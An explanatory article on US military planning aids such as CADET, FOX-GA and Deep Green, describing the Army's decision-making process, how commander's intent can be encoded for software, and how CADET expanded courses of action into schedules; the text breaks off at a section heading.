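# Military planning aids that generate courses of action from a commander's guidance: CADET, FOX-GA and Deep Green

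## How a staff turns a commander's guidance into a plan

Military planning aids are programs that generate, expand or evaluate courses of action for a human staff. A course of action (COA) is one broad way of accomplishing a mission. It sets out roughly which force goes where and what it does there, before anyone works out the detailed plan. Since the 1980s the US Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, have paid for a series of such programs. FOX-GA, CADET and Deep Green each took on a different part of the military decision-making process (MDMP), the Army's name for planning work that officers otherwise do by hand. Branch (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational-Level Planning*, traces the basic method to a 1972 staff manual.

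Much of the research concerns the brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers with its own artillery, engineers, medics and repair shops. In a battle, these units may have hundreds of tasks, many of which depend on one another. The brigade's planning staff starts from the order issued by the next higher headquarters and the guidance of its own commander. Guidance here means everything the commander gives the staff to plan from, including limits on risk, any approaches the commander prefers or has ruled out and, most importantly, the commander's intent.

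### The commander's intent

ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's 2019 manual on command, defines the commander's intent as a short, plain statement of the operation's purpose and the military end state the commander wants. The purpose is the broad reason for the operation in relation to what the higher commander is trying to achieve. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation is over, such as the friendly force's position relative to the enemy, the ground and the civilian population. Commanders may add key tasks, each with its own purpose, that the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of terrain. The statement should fit into a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels of command down can remember. Commanders write it themselves. The manual quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who recalled that he never wrote an operation order during the war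 but always drafted the paragraph on his intention.

The same manual reprints a letter that illustrates the idea. On April 4, 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman that he wanted all parts of the Union army to work together. Sherman was to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and get as far into the enemy's interior as he could, damaging the resources for war as he went. "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," Grant wrote, and he asked Sherman to send him one. Sherman replied six days later with a plan, promising to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. In today's terms, breaking up Johnston's army is a key task and the combined effort is the purpose, while the end state is only implied.

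Commanders expect that the plan will at some point no longer fit the situation, so they write an intent that will still apply when that happens. Under ADP 6-0, subordinates follow their orders until the enemy does something unforeseen or a better opportunity than the original course of action appears. They must then act on their own judgment, within the limits set by the intent. The manual's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones, which made the plan useless within hours. Small groups of men who had lost their units still understood that the purpose was to create a buffer ahead of the troops landing by sea, and they attacked whatever German and Italian positions they found nearby.

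Ryan's *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, distinguishes intent, the broad aim of an operation, from "intentions", the plan for achieving that aim. Ryan found that commanders and doctrine writers had used the two words interchangeably since 1905, and blamed this for continuing confusion over what an intent statement should contain. The distinction is useful for thinking about software because an officer can enter the intentions into a program as a list of tasks and still leave out the intent.

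The Army's official definition of commander's intent has changed over the years these programs span. Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, quotes the 1993 operations manual, in which the intent describes the desired end state and concisely expresses the purpose. The 2008 version, as quoted in the magazine Armchair General, starts with what the force must do and the conditions it must establish. The 2019 definition puts the purpose first and leaves the format to the commander. The definitions differ in emphasis, but all include purpose and end state, and an officer who had learned the 1993 text would have little trouble with the current one.

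### From the mission to the order

The process has seven steps in the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, the 1997 manual that was current when FOX-GA and CADET were new:

1. receipt of mission
2. mission analysis
3. COA development
4. COA analysis
5. COA comparison
6. COA approval
7. orders production

After the higher headquarters' order arrives, the staff works out what it requires, a step called mission analysis. The staff lists the order's stated and implied tasks, identifies the essential ones, and separates facts from assumptions. It also records constraints and shortfalls, and the intelligence officers study the terrain and the enemy. The main written results are a problem statement, a mission statement, and often criteria for judging the courses of action.

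COA development is the inventive step, and it produces a COA sketch and a COA statement for each option. The sketch is an annotated map with symbols for units and arrows for movements, and the statement is the accompanying text. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) gives a typical line from a statement, in which Task Force Arrow attacks along axis Bull to finish destroying the 2nd Red Battalion. The paper also points out that neither document can replace the other. A reader can see from the sketch where a task force is going but cannot easily infer why, whereas the statement normally gives the purpose. In one of the paper's examples, a mechanized infantry task force attacks to destroy an enemy battalion in order to stop that battalion and a second one from taking the offensive. If the second battalion moved elsewhere, the sketch would still show the same arrow, but part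 of the reason for the attack would be gone.

Commanders normally want at least three courses of action to consider, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016). The options must differ in substance, whether in the make-up and use of the force, the unit that makes the main effort, or the use of terrain.

In COA analysis, which officers call wargaming, the staff tests a friendly course of action step by step against a possible enemy one, usually the most likely or the most dangerous. The staff takes a friendly action, works out how the enemy would react, and decides how to counter that reaction. Along the way, it fills in what the sketch left out: it breaks the few broad tasks into the hundreds of supporting tasks they need, assigns each to a unit, picks routes and locations, and estimates times, fuel, ammunition and losses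 on both sides.

This is slow because the estimates depend on each other. Kott and colleagues describe a unit that must act quite differently if it reaches a place a few minutes after the enemy instead of a few minutes before. To avoid detection, the unit may have to take a longer route, which changes its arrival time and fuel consumption and perhaps adds a resupply stop that another unit must provide. An officer who changes one entry therefore has to check many others.

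The staff records the outcome in a synchronization matrix, a table with time across the top and types of activity, such as maneuver, logistics or intelligence, down the side. Each cell shows what the units in that row are doing in that period, where, and in support of whom. Reading down a column shows whether, for example, the artillery is firing when the infantry needs it. The staff uses the matrix to judge whether the course of action is feasible, how likely it is to succeed against a particular enemy course, and at which points units must act together. Kott and colleagues are clear that the staff does not mean it as a script for the battle.

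The staff then compares the wargamed options, and the commander chooses the one that best accomplishes the intent for the resources it uses. During orders production, the staff writes the chosen option as an order with five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal).

Little of this has changed since. According to *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, an official U.S. Army announcement, the process was moved from field manual FM 6-0 to FM 5-0 to give planners a single reference. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on large-scale combat, calls the MDMP the primary planning process for division staffs and uses the same names for the steps. Harrell adds that once a division is fighting, the staff repeats the steps for each phase, with one cell controlling the current fight, another refining the plan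 for the next, and a third planning what comes after. Harrell also quotes the doctrinal view that any plan is an "interim product", to be judged by whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens.

### Few people and few options

At the time of the early planning aids, a brigade staff planned in a tent stretched from the back of one or two trucks, using folding tables and maps covered with acetate sheets. Rasch and colleagues describe a core staff of four or five officers, from captains to lieutenant colonels, supported by a larger subordinate staff. They estimate that detailed analysis of the courses of action took two to eight hours. Kott and colleagues give the same time for a division, which had 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons to coordinate, but mention only three or four people doing the work. Kott is an author of both papers, so the matching times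 should be counted as one estimate.

Because planning takes those hours, the staff examines few alternatives. Rasch and colleagues write that time pressure forces planners to limit drastically the number and variety of options they analyze. In their own trial with officers at Fort Leavenworth, they asked for three sketches and statements but a synchronization matrix only for the option the group had judged best, which gives an idea of the normal ratio. They also complain that planners enter the same information repeatedly, because a PowerPoint drawing does not record what its shapes stand for and so no later program can use it.

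These accounts come from people who were building or testing software meant to speed up the process, so they had some reason to dwell on its slowness. But people with no stake in CADET report much the same. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army lessons-learned handbook, says that units short of time often leave out steps. Harrell reports that in most of the large command-post exercises that Army trainers observe, divisions skip COA analysis and send a conceptual plan straight to publication. Harrell thinks a properly manned plans cell can complete all the steps in about two days, but that doing so every day is unrealistic, especially for several courses of action. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, describes 14 students at the Army's staff college who took about five hours to complete mission analysis alone, though an experienced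 staff might be quicker.

### Where a program can enter

Researchers had tried to bring artificial intelligence into military headquarters before CADET, FOX-GA or Deep Green existed. In the second half of the 1980s, Lockheed's AirLand Battle Management project (ALBM) set out to give Army staffs planning aids that drew on encoded expert knowledge. In the early 1990s, SRI International used its general-purpose planning program, SIPE-2, to build SOCAP, which planned joint operations in response to crises. Kott and colleagues later considered SIPE-2 for CADET but decided against it, partly because it had no built-in way to reason about an enemy's responses.

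The later systems each handled a narrower part of the work. FOX-GA, which researchers at the University of Illinois built in the late 1990s with money from the Army Research Laboratory, handled COA development by searching for new courses of action. Rasch and colleagues called this step highly creative and left it out of their trial.

A program can also work out the details of a course of action that a human has already chosen, which is the work done in COA analysis. CADET did this. The company Carnegie Group developed it with sponsorship from the Army's Communications-Electronics Command, and Army officers tried it out in an experiment funded in fiscal year 2000.

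The remaining opportunity for a planning aid comes after the commander approves the plan. Rasch and colleagues thought the gap between planning and execution was unacceptably wide, and partly blamed planning that was too slow to keep up with events. Deep Green, a DARPA program that began in 2008, was meant to explore the futures that might follow from a commander's sketch, and to keep doing so during the operation.

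How much information a program needs about the commander's purpose depends on the stage at which it is used. CADET received courses of action that a human had already judged to serve the intent, and Kott and colleagues concede that the quality of the result depended heavily on the sketch and statement it was given. A program that generates its own courses of action can't rely on that earlier judgment, so it needs a test for telling good options from bad ones. If the test leaves out the reason for the operation, the program may rank highly a plan that is of no use to the commander. During execution, the tasks in the original plan may no longer apply, leaving the purpose and end state as the remaining guidance.

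## Stating the commander's purpose in a form a program can use

Forbus, Usher and Chapman, in *Sketching for Military Courses of Action Diagrams*, give a typical line from a COA statement: unit Alpha will defend the Toofar Bridge in order to prevent the enemy, Red, from moving reinforcements across it. An officer can infer much that this line doesn't state. If Red finds a ford upstream, defending the bridge no longer helps much, and somebody should watch the ford. If engineers can blow up the bridge and no friendly unit will want to cross it later, Alpha may not have to defend it. A program can reach such conclusions only if someone has stated the purpose in a form that the program can check against a plan or its results.

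A designer can state the commander's purpose in at least five forms. The table shows the bridge order in each. All the versions are invented except the purpose clause, which comes from Forbus and colleagues.

| Form | The bridge order in that form |
|---|---|
| Purpose clause attached to a task | Alpha defends the bridge *in order to prevent* Red from moving reinforcements across it |
| Label on a task | Alpha defends the bridge; task type "deny crossing" |
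| Score to maximize | One point for each Red company still west of the river after six hours |
| Goal state | After six hours, all Red reinforcements are west of the river |
| Constraint on the whole path | At no time in the six hours is any Red reinforcement east of the river |

The purpose clause records the officer's own reason for one task, so later readers of the plan can see why Alpha is there. But the software can only treat the words after "in order to" as text until somebody defines "prevent" and "reinforcements" in terms it can test.

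A label is much easier for a program to process. Given "deny crossing", the program can look up the artillery and engineer support such tasks usually need. But labels come from a fixed list, and this one omits which enemy force matters and why. CADET used task labels, as the next section explains.

Programs that search through many options need a score to rank them. FOX-GA used two fitness functions, each a formula that scores an option. A score also gives credit for partial success. But someone has to decide how to weigh one outcome against another, such as how many friendly losses to accept for delaying one Red company, and anything that earns no points has no effect on the ranking.

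The goal state leaves the means open, so it covers both the ford and the demolition, and it is close to what Army doctrine calls the end state. But the program checks only the final state, so it would pass a plan in which a Red company crossed in the second hour, shot up a supply column and withdrew in the fifth. The constraint on the whole path rules out that plan, but it also rules out one in which a single Red vehicle is across for ten minutes, and a simple pass-or-fail test rates that second plan no higher than a rout.

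### Storing what the symbols stand for

A program must identify a task before it can attach a purpose to it, and officers draw their tasks as diagrams. Researchers at Northwestern University first tried to recover the tasks from the shapes in the drawings. *Qualitative Spatial Interpretation of Course-of-Action Diagrams* (Ferguson, Rasch and colleagues, 2000) describes the program COADD, which worked on simplified line drawings. COADD used 37 geometric rules to cover 18 basic kinds of object and relation. One rule identified a rectangle with a horizontal ellipse inside it as a friendly armored unit, and another assigned any unit within an attack arrow to that attack.

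The researchers then used COADD's descriptions to search a library of ten diagrams for the earlier plan most similar to a new one, since an earlier plan can help planners foresee side effects of the new one. Results were adequate for simple attacks. As the diagrams became more complex, Ferguson and colleagues found that they increasingly needed to match plans by intent, which COADD could not infer, although it did recover what Ryan calls intentions.

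Their next program, the Geographic Reasoner, took drawings in which the user had already identified each symbol. It answered 182 of 190 test questions about four diagrams correctly. The questions were about distances, directions, routes and areas of responsibility, all of which a program can compute from positions on a map, and none were about why a unit was moving.

COA Creator, a sketching tool from the same Northwestern group, also did not use symbol recognition. It was an early version of Forbus and colleagues' nuSketch Battlespace. The officer picks a symbol's meaning from a panel called a glyph bar, presses a Draw button, and draws the symbol on the map. Each glyph consists of the ink and a knowledge-base entry for what the ink represents. To keep the panel small, the designers split unit symbols into separate choices. Fourteen types of friendly unit, seven sizes and three levels of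 strength give 294 symbols, which the program assembles as needed.

A task is an entry with slots for the unit that acts, the place, and the unit or thing acted upon. The officer can fill these slots by dragging symbols into them. Forbus and colleagues chose slots because officers did not agree on what the shape of a task symbol meant. Many, but far from all, drew the "defend" symbol around the place to be defended, so the program takes the participants from the slots and not from the shape. The arrangement had an unexpected advantage, since almost all of the group's military experts hated drawing unit symbols and preferred to have a neat one placed for them.

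After this step, the computer has a record linking Alpha to the task of defending the Toofar Bridge. The record still lacks the reason for the defense because no mark on the map represents it.

### Adding the reason

In the system that officers tried at Fort Leavenworth, the purpose came from a separate program, a tool from the company Alphatech with which a planner built the COA statement out of structured sentences. The tool filled in units and tasks from the sketch, and the planner added what the sketch lacked, including the purpose. A sentence could give a task and then, after "in order to", a purpose. The mechanized infantry order described earlier is one of these sentences, and Rasch and colleagues print it with wording such as "attacks to destroys" and "from engages in offensive operations". The odd grammar suggests that the tool was joining stored terms. That would help a planning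 aid, because the verb "prevent", the two battalions and the activity to be prevented would each be available as a separate item.

The team now had two partial records of the same COA, one with the positions and routes and the other with the purpose. A third program, a fusion engine from the company Teknowledge, merged the two into one file and removed inconsistencies between them. A translator then converted the result into the format CADET needed.

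Officers did not much like this way of working and said they would rather enter the sketch and the statement in a single step. They also kept looking for one simple way to write the statement and avoided the tool's more flexible methods. A planner under time pressure is likely to skip a purpose that takes several menus to express.

DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases program, which ran from 1997 to 1999, used similar statements in software that criticized COAs written by humans. Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues give an example in restricted English in *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base*. A brigade attacks to penetrate an enemy regiment in order to enable a second, armored brigade to seize an objective named Slam. One of the first brigade's task forces makes the main attack for the same purpose. Another pins down three enemy companies to prevent them from interfering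 with the main attack.

Written this way, the purposes form a chain that a program could follow to determine that pinning down the three companies no longer serves a purpose once the main attack has succeeded. The teams' shared vocabulary, taken from CYC, a large general knowledge base, had a category for military purposes separate from those for tasks and operations.

A program could store the purpose without reasoning with it. In sample assessments that Tecuci and colleagues published from their own critic, Disciple-COA, the main attack gets credit for the military principle of mass because its force ratio at the decisive point is 10.6, against a recommended 3.0. The course of action gets credit for security because one of its tasks destroys an enemy reconnaissance unit. Neither judgment depends on the purposes stated after "in order to".

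By 2003 the Northwestern group had added a way to state purpose to the sketching program. After consulting officers at length, they settled on a template with four slots. The first takes one of three words, *enable*, *prevent* or *maintain*. The others take an actor, an operation such as attacking or controlling, and an object. A valid entry would be "Prevent, Red, controlling, Toofar Bridge". The group reports that the template covered a surprisingly wide range of purposes. Planners could also fill it in for enemy tasks, which wargaming requires.

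An officer can list several actors or objects in those slots, which amounts to "and", but the template has no place for "or", for "at least", or for what to do if the main aim fails. A companion timeline can order one side's tasks but cannot link them to the other side's, since a planner usually doesn't know the enemy's schedule. Forbus and colleagues acknowledge that the program therefore cannot express an order to hold fire until the enemy is close.

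In both the statement tool and the template, an officer chooses the task and then explains it. *Operationalizing Tactical Representations* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that plays the strategy game Freeciv and starts with the goal instead. Its knowledge base lists the goal that each general tactic achieves, such as minimizing the number of enemy units for "search and destroy". When a goal becomes active, the program looks for a tactic with a matching effect, records it in the COA, and fills in the units as they become available.

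Purpose therefore affects what the program does, which it did not in Disciple-COA's printed assessments. But the stated goal is attached to the type of tactic, so it is the same every time that tactic is used. The program would need a further entry to record a commander's reason for defending a particular bridge on a particular day.

### The LIME report's translation of intent

Goldman, Nelson and colleagues (2007), in *Deep Green Seedling Language for Investigating Myriad Eventualities (LIME)*, went further than the other designers in turning the whole of a commander's intent into something a computer could evaluate. DARPA funded the work before Deep Green started, to give the program's separate parts a common language. Deep Green was to build a futures graph, a network of possible future situations and the decisions or events that lead between them. The software would have to compare these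 situations with the intent automatically, many times over, to judge how good each one was.

The report defines commander's intent as a statement of the goal the commander is trying to achieve through a course of action (COA). It distinguishes intent from the rules of engagement, which change less often and limit how forces may behave. Intent and the rules of engagement together determine how far a person or program may modify the commander's original COA if it proves infeasible.

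Goldman and colleagues observe that the definitions of intent in doctrine suit human readers better than computer programs. They divide intent into four elements and give each a formal counterpart:

- **Purpose** becomes a goal state. Their example is to prevent the enemy from gaining control of a maneuver corridor.
- **Desired end state** also becomes a goal state, such as still having at least 50% of the current fuel.
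- **Key tasks** become abstract tasks, named tasks that a planner can later break down into concrete ones. "Defeat in detail", which means beating an enemy force one part at a time, is an example.
- **Qualifiers**, the conditions on how the force does all this, become trajectory constraints, which apply to the whole path of the operation.

In Army doctrine, the purpose connects the operation to what the higher commander is trying to do. Putting purpose and end state into the same form can lose that connection, because a description of the final situation need not contain it. In the corridor example, "prevent" also covers the whole operation, but a plan could pass a test applied only at the end even if the enemy had held the corridor for a day and then left. A trajectory constraint would fit better, and LIME could express one with operators borrowed from PDDL3, a standard language for planning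 problems. These operators let a designer require that a condition hold always, at some time, within a time limit, at most once, or before some other condition.

The report's main example of a trajectory constraint comes from a humanitarian scenario in a fictional African country, Binni. Guerrillas have poisoned the rivers, and a United Nations battalion must fly a survey party to a series of sites to take samples. The commander orders troops to secure each site before the party arrives.

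One way to encode this is to define "collect a sample" as two steps, securing the site and then sampling it. Goldman and colleagues reject that solution because it builds the commander's wish into the definition of sampling, so the rule would apply to every way of sampling a planner could use. They prefer to accept a COA only if, for every sampling action, it also contains a securing action that starts before the sampling and ends after it. The rule has to specify the end because the order mentions only the arrival. Any soldier would take the order to mean that the site stays secure during the visit, but this has to be written out for the program.

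The draft code requires a securing action that covers the right period but does not require it to be at the same site. As written, the rule would let a plan that kept one site secure all day count as securing the other sites too. Goldman and colleagues offer the code only as an illustration, and one extra condition would fix it, but the mistake shows how easily a formal version of an obvious order can go wrong.

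Such a rule can catch two flaws in the scenario's own COA. The order lists six sites for the survey party to visit, but the companies' tasks include securing only five of them, leaving out site 7. A check against the constraint would find this at once. Without that check, according to the report, the danger would appear only in simulation, and only if somebody had entered an enemy COA in which guerrillas ambush the party.

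The other flaw is that two companies have orders to secure site 4 with no coordination between them, so one might fire on the other as it arrives. This part of the plan still satisfies the commander's constraint, because the commander had not thought it necessary to state a rule against friendly fire.

LIME also separates doctrinal constraints from physical ones. Doctrine may recommend three attackers for every defender in a certain task, while a physical constraint requires that a unit ordered to fire on the enemy have weapons that can do so. A program that enforces both equally strictly will rule out every unconventional plan before the commander sees it, but a program that leaves doctrine out may suggest plans that no competent officer would consider. Disciple-COA had used the three-to-one figure reasonably, to comment on plans rather than forbid them.

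The report covers the purposes of individual tasks less completely than the older statement tool does. Goldman and colleagues list as unresolved how far Deep Green's planning models need to represent the purposes of actions, meaning their indirect effects. They expected simulation to supply much of this information. They also propose that the mission, risks and obstacles be attached to the COA as attributes that no program needs to interpret. Since the mission statement normally includes the purpose, an officer's "in order to" could pass through the entire system without any component using it.

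### Defeat the enemy, or failing that, delay him

Real situations will seldom match an intent exactly, so the LIME report requires Deep Green to measure partial matches. It calls this measure of progress toward the intent "value" and lists it alongside likelihood and flexibility, which is how many good options remain open. The report does not specify a formula for value. One is easy to imagine for fuel stocks, since 48% is nearly as good as 50%. But for the survey party, securing five of the six sites is much worse than securing all six if the guerrillas are waiting at the last one.

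The report's river-defense scenario, adapted from a 1994 Marine Corps tactics workbook, is harder still. A Marine battalion holds the east bank of a river with three bridges. An enemy mechanized regiment is approaching and could reach the river in about 30 minutes. The battalion's mission is to defeat any enemy forces in its zone or, failing that, to delay and disrupt their advance.

Goldman and colleagues point out that the word "or" allows two different COAs. In the cautious one, the battalion digs in along the river to cause the enemy as much delay and as many losses as it can at each crossing. This gives up the initiative, and the enemy may find a quick way across. In the bold one, two companies lure the enemy over the southern bridges and hold them for 90 minutes while the tanks and the other companies cross the northern bridge and strike the enemy's flank. That plan needs extra aircraft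 and a reserve battalion that the commander doesn't control.

The two COAs also have different consequences if they fail. If the cautious defense fails, the enemy will still have had to fight through the whole battalion. If the flanking force is late or loses its battle, the enemy crosses against a much smaller force, and the battalion may not even achieve the delay.

The report gives no probabilities for the outcomes. The figures below are invented to show what different encodings of the mission would do.

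| COA | Enemy defeated | Enemy delayed | Enemy breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| Bold | 50% | 5% | 45% |

A program told to maximize the chance of defeating the enemy picks the bold COA, which has a 50% chance of doing so, against 10% for the cautious one. If the goal is "defeated or delayed", the program picks the cautious COA, which has an 85% chance against 55% for the bold one. Both goals use words from the mission, but each leaves out part of it. The first gives no value to delaying the enemy, and the second values delay as much as defeat.

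A score can express something in between. Let defeat be worth 1, breakthrough 0, and delay some value *v* between them. The expected scores are then:

- cautious: 0.10 + 0.75*v*
- bold: 0.50 + 0.05*v*

The two COAs score equally when 0.70*v* = 0.40, so *v* is about 0.57. The program recommends the cautious COA if *v* is higher and the bold one if it is lower. A commander whose *v* is 0.57 would be equally content with a certain delay or a gamble with a 57% chance of defeating the enemy and a 43% chance of letting him through. Few commanders have ever stated such a number, and the phrase "failing that, at a minimum" doesn't specify one.

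The two halves of that phrase suggest different rules for choosing a COA. "Failing that" suggests a strict order of preference, in which delay counts only when the chances of defeating the enemy are equal. This rule favors the bold COA. "At a minimum" suggests a required chance of at least delaying the enemy. If the commander requires 80%, only the cautious COA qualifies. If 50% is enough, both qualify, and the bold one is preferable because it has a higher chance of defeating the enemy.

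The calculation so far also treats every breakthrough as equally bad, which contradicts the scenario. Suppose a breakthrough after the bold COA scores −0.2, because so little stands in the enemy's way, while one after the cautious COA still scores 0. The recommendation then switches at a *v* of about 0.44, so a commander who values a delay at half a victory would now get the opposite recommendation.

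The report itself has this problem. Its detailed descriptions of the two COAs give the commander's intent as delaying the enemy in the cautious one and destroying him in the bold one. Each plan then has an aim that suits it, and a program that measured each plan against its own aim could not show the commander which one better served the original mission.

An intent can also change once the fighting starts. In the report's continuation of the scenario, the higher commander has overruled the bold COA, and the enemy is forcing his way over the middle bridge. The battalion commander draws up new options, one of which sends a company across the southern bridge to attack the enemy's flank. Goldman and colleagues ask what Deep Green should do if a new option implies a different intent. It might ask the commander to confirm the change, delete the futures that no longer match, or stop marking the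 old futures as intended and so rate them as less likely. They leave the choice to the program's developers. Only the request for confirmation would alert the commander that the software was now rating the options against a different aim.

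## Expanding a course of action the commander has chosen

Carnegie Group started work on CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, in 1996 under a federal program that funds research by small businesses. Ground, Kott and Budd write in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* that they concentrated on COA analysis because many other groups were already working on the rest of the process. Kott and colleagues add that analysis takes more time than any other step.

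Several military organizations tried the software over the next few years. DARPA used it in its Command Post of the Future program, where developers also connected it to FOX-GA. The Army's battle laboratory at Fort Huachuca paired it with an intelligence system to plan the use of scouts and drones and to test enemy courses of action against friendly ones. The Army's battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth built the officers' trial described earlier around it.

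### What goes in and what comes out

CADET receives the officer's sketch and statement as a list of formal entries. The table gives the four kinds of entry, with examples from a sample that Kott and colleagues published.

| Kind of entry | Usual number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5–50 | Red-Co-1, an enemy armor company at 80% strength |
| Control measures | 50–500 | Sword, an area to seize |
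| High-level activities | 2–20 | Attack Red-Co-1, intent = attrit |
| Timing constraints | 2–20 | Seizing Sword ends no more than two hours before the attack starts |

Control measures are the lines, areas and routes that a commander marks on the map to coordinate units. The staff can enter activities for either side, including what it expects the enemy to do. To "attrit" an enemy force is to wear it down through losses, and that label is the only item in the sample that relates to the attack's purpose.

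Some entries leave CADET a choice. For example, the entry for seizing Sword lists several battalions that could do the job, and CADET picks one. Most entries also have attributes that the officer can fill in or leave at their defaults.

CADET takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop of the time to produce a plan of up to 500 scheduled actions. It shows them as a synchronization matrix or as moving symbols on a map. It also tracks supplies. In one sample, a battalion's stock of tank shells falls from 59% to 31%, and colored cells mark the shortage. The planner then edits the plan directly or changes the original course of action and runs the program again. Kott and colleagues say planners typically reached a satisfactory plan in 5 to 30 minutes.

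CADET's designers wanted it to work like a spreadsheet, in which an officer changes one entry and sees everything else recalculated within seconds. This goal shaped many of their later choices, including several that made the plans worse in theory.

### Building the plan in small batches

CADET builds its plan in batches of about 10 to 20 activities, or around 5% of the total. Within a batch it repeats four steps:

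1. Pick the most pressing activity left, judged by how little room its timing leaves and how important it is.
2. Expand it into the smaller activities it requires, including any movement.
3. Narrow the times at which the connected activities can take place.
4. Assign a unit and a time slot, and record the fuel, ammunition and losses.

The program works in small batches to handle the interdependence that makes manual wargaming slow. Each expansion can use the times and losses already worked out for earlier batches. If the program expanded the whole plan before scheduling it, it would choose tasks without knowing when units would arrive or how strong they would be. Kott and colleagues report that very large and very small batches both tended to give lower-quality plans.

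The second step relies on the knowledge base, CADET's store of rules about each class of activity. For example, to lay a minefield with artillery shells that scatter mines, the program looks for a suitable artillery unit, first among the guns the division provides and then among those of the brigade's main effort. If the unit is too far away, the rule adds a move to the nearest point within range. As printed, the rule also adds a full resupply if the unit is short of both mines and fuel, and a refuel if it is short only of fuel, but does nothing if it is short only of mines. The working program probably handled that case, since Kott and colleagues say elsewhere that the expansion depends on whether the unit has enough mines. Still, someone had to anticipate every such combination, and the team found that expansion rules took the most work of any part of the knowledge base to write and maintain.

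For the third step, each activity has a window of possible start times and another of possible end times. In an example from Kott and colleagues, SEIZE must start between 30 minutes and two hours before SECURE. To illustrate with invented windows, suppose SEIZE can start from 1:00 to 2:00 after the operation begins, and SECURE from 0:00 to 3:00. SECURE can then start no earlier than 1:00 + 0:30 = 1:30 and no later than 2:00 + 2:00 = 4:00. CADET keeps only the times that are also in the original window, so SECURE's window narrows to 1:30–3:00.

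The program passes SECURE's new window to any activity connected with it, which may narrow that activity's window too. Fixing the start of SEIZE at 2:00 would leave only 2:30 to 3:00 for SECURE. If the only battalion able to carry out SECURE were busy until 3:15, no start time would remain and the plan would have a fault.

CADET needed a definition of "start", because an attack might start when the unit sets off, when it enters the area, or when it first fires at its target. Ground and colleagues found that officers who wanted two attacks to start together usually meant first contact with the enemy and cared less about when the units set off. CADET therefore has an "anchor point" for each class of activity that marks its start. For a seizure, this is the first movement inside the area to be seized, so the approach march comes before the start.

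CADET assigns units by a simpler process, going through the candidates in order and taking the first one with a free slot in the right time window. The team had planned to use a more sophisticated scheduling method but preferred simple rules because they ran faster and users found the results easier to understand.

CADET plans movement using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding the path through a network with the lowest total weight. The network represents the ground that vehicles can cross, and the weight of each stretch can reflect travel time or exposure to the enemy. The choice of weight matters because the fastest road may be in view of the enemy's guns.

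Losses come from a modified version of a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. With *A* for the attacker's strength, *D* for the defender's, *a* and *d* for the two sides' postures, *t* for terrain and *K* for a constant, the personnel losses are:

- attacker: *K* × *a* × (*D* × *t* × *d* / *A*)^0.41
- defender: *K* × *d* × (*D* × *t* × *d* / *A*)^−0.41

If *a*, *d* and *t* are all 1 and the attacker is three times as strong as the defender, the attacker's losses are 0.64*K* and the defender's are 1.57*K*. Doubling the attacker's strength always reduces its losses by about a quarter and raises the defender's by about a third. According to Ground and colleagues, Dupuy's original version gave results that users did not expect, so the team adjusted it with panels of serving and retired officers. The estimates therefore match what experienced officers believe about battle, which helps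 users accept them but is a weaker test than a comparison with real losses.

The bookkeeping can reveal problems that planners tend to overlook. Ground and colleagues report that officers who wanted a drone to watch a target continuously generally discounted the time each aircraft needed for refueling and maintenance. In an invented example, a drone spends an hour flying out, two hours over the target, an hour flying back and two hours on the ground. It is on station for two hours in every six, so continuous coverage takes three drones. A schedule shows this requirement, which is hidden in a sketch with a single drone symbol over the target.

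### Action, reaction, counteraction

CADET's rules for dealing with the enemy follow the same routine as wargaming by hand. The best example is a forward passage of lines, in which one unit moves through positions that another friendly unit holds and then attacks the enemy. Both units are vulnerable to artillery during the passage.

In Kott and colleagues' example, the 1st Brigade passes through the 2nd. When CADET expands this activity, a rule checks whether the enemy has artillery within range of the crossing. If so, the program adds enemy artillery fire on the passage points, starting 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. Another rule, for artillery fire, checks for friendly guns within range and adds two activities, one to find the enemy artillery and one to fire on it, both timed to coincide with the enemy's fire. CADET then estimates the losses and ammunition for all these activities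 and enters them in the matrix.

The enemy's reaction comes before the action it responds to, because an enemy who notices two brigades preparing may open fire before the first vehicle moves. Planning for this reaction means the friendly guns already have their orders and can reply within seconds.

Counter-battery fire, which is fire aimed at the enemy's guns, is itself artillery fire, so the same rule could produce an enemy response to it, then a response to that response, and so on forever. CADET stops after the third step. Kott and colleagues say that military experts recommended this limit and that their own tests supported it. Further steps added detail without making the plan more useful, since nobody could know whether even the first enemy reaction would happen.

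However, the cut-off can cause a plan to miss a trap. Ground and colleagues mention that US forces have sometimes fired in the hope that enemy artillery would fire back and expose itself to destruction. An enemy could do the same at the passage points by firing a few guns, waiting for the American artillery to fire back, and then hitting it with a second battery kept silent until then. The second battery's fire would be the fourth step, so the plan would include no preparation for it.

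CADET can also choose the wrong enemy reaction. The knowledge base may list several reactions to an action, with conditions for selecting among them, but the program never plays out the alternatives to find the best one for the enemy. Kott and colleagues concede that a rule might produce a reaction that is very easy to defeat in the circumstances. An intelligent enemy would avoid it, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong. For instance, an enemy with few guns might hold his fire at the passage until the 1st Brigade was in the open and beyond the range of its supporting artillery.

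Officers who graded CADET's plans without knowing their origin never felt that it had neglected the enemy. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) explain that this apparent foresight is "largely an illusion". CADET works backwards from the key events in the human's course of action and adds the preparations each one needs. It appears to anticipate an artillery duel because an officer put a passage of lines in the plan and an expert had written a rule about passages. Kott and Ownby add that CADET cannot reason about deception.

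### The methods the designers turned down

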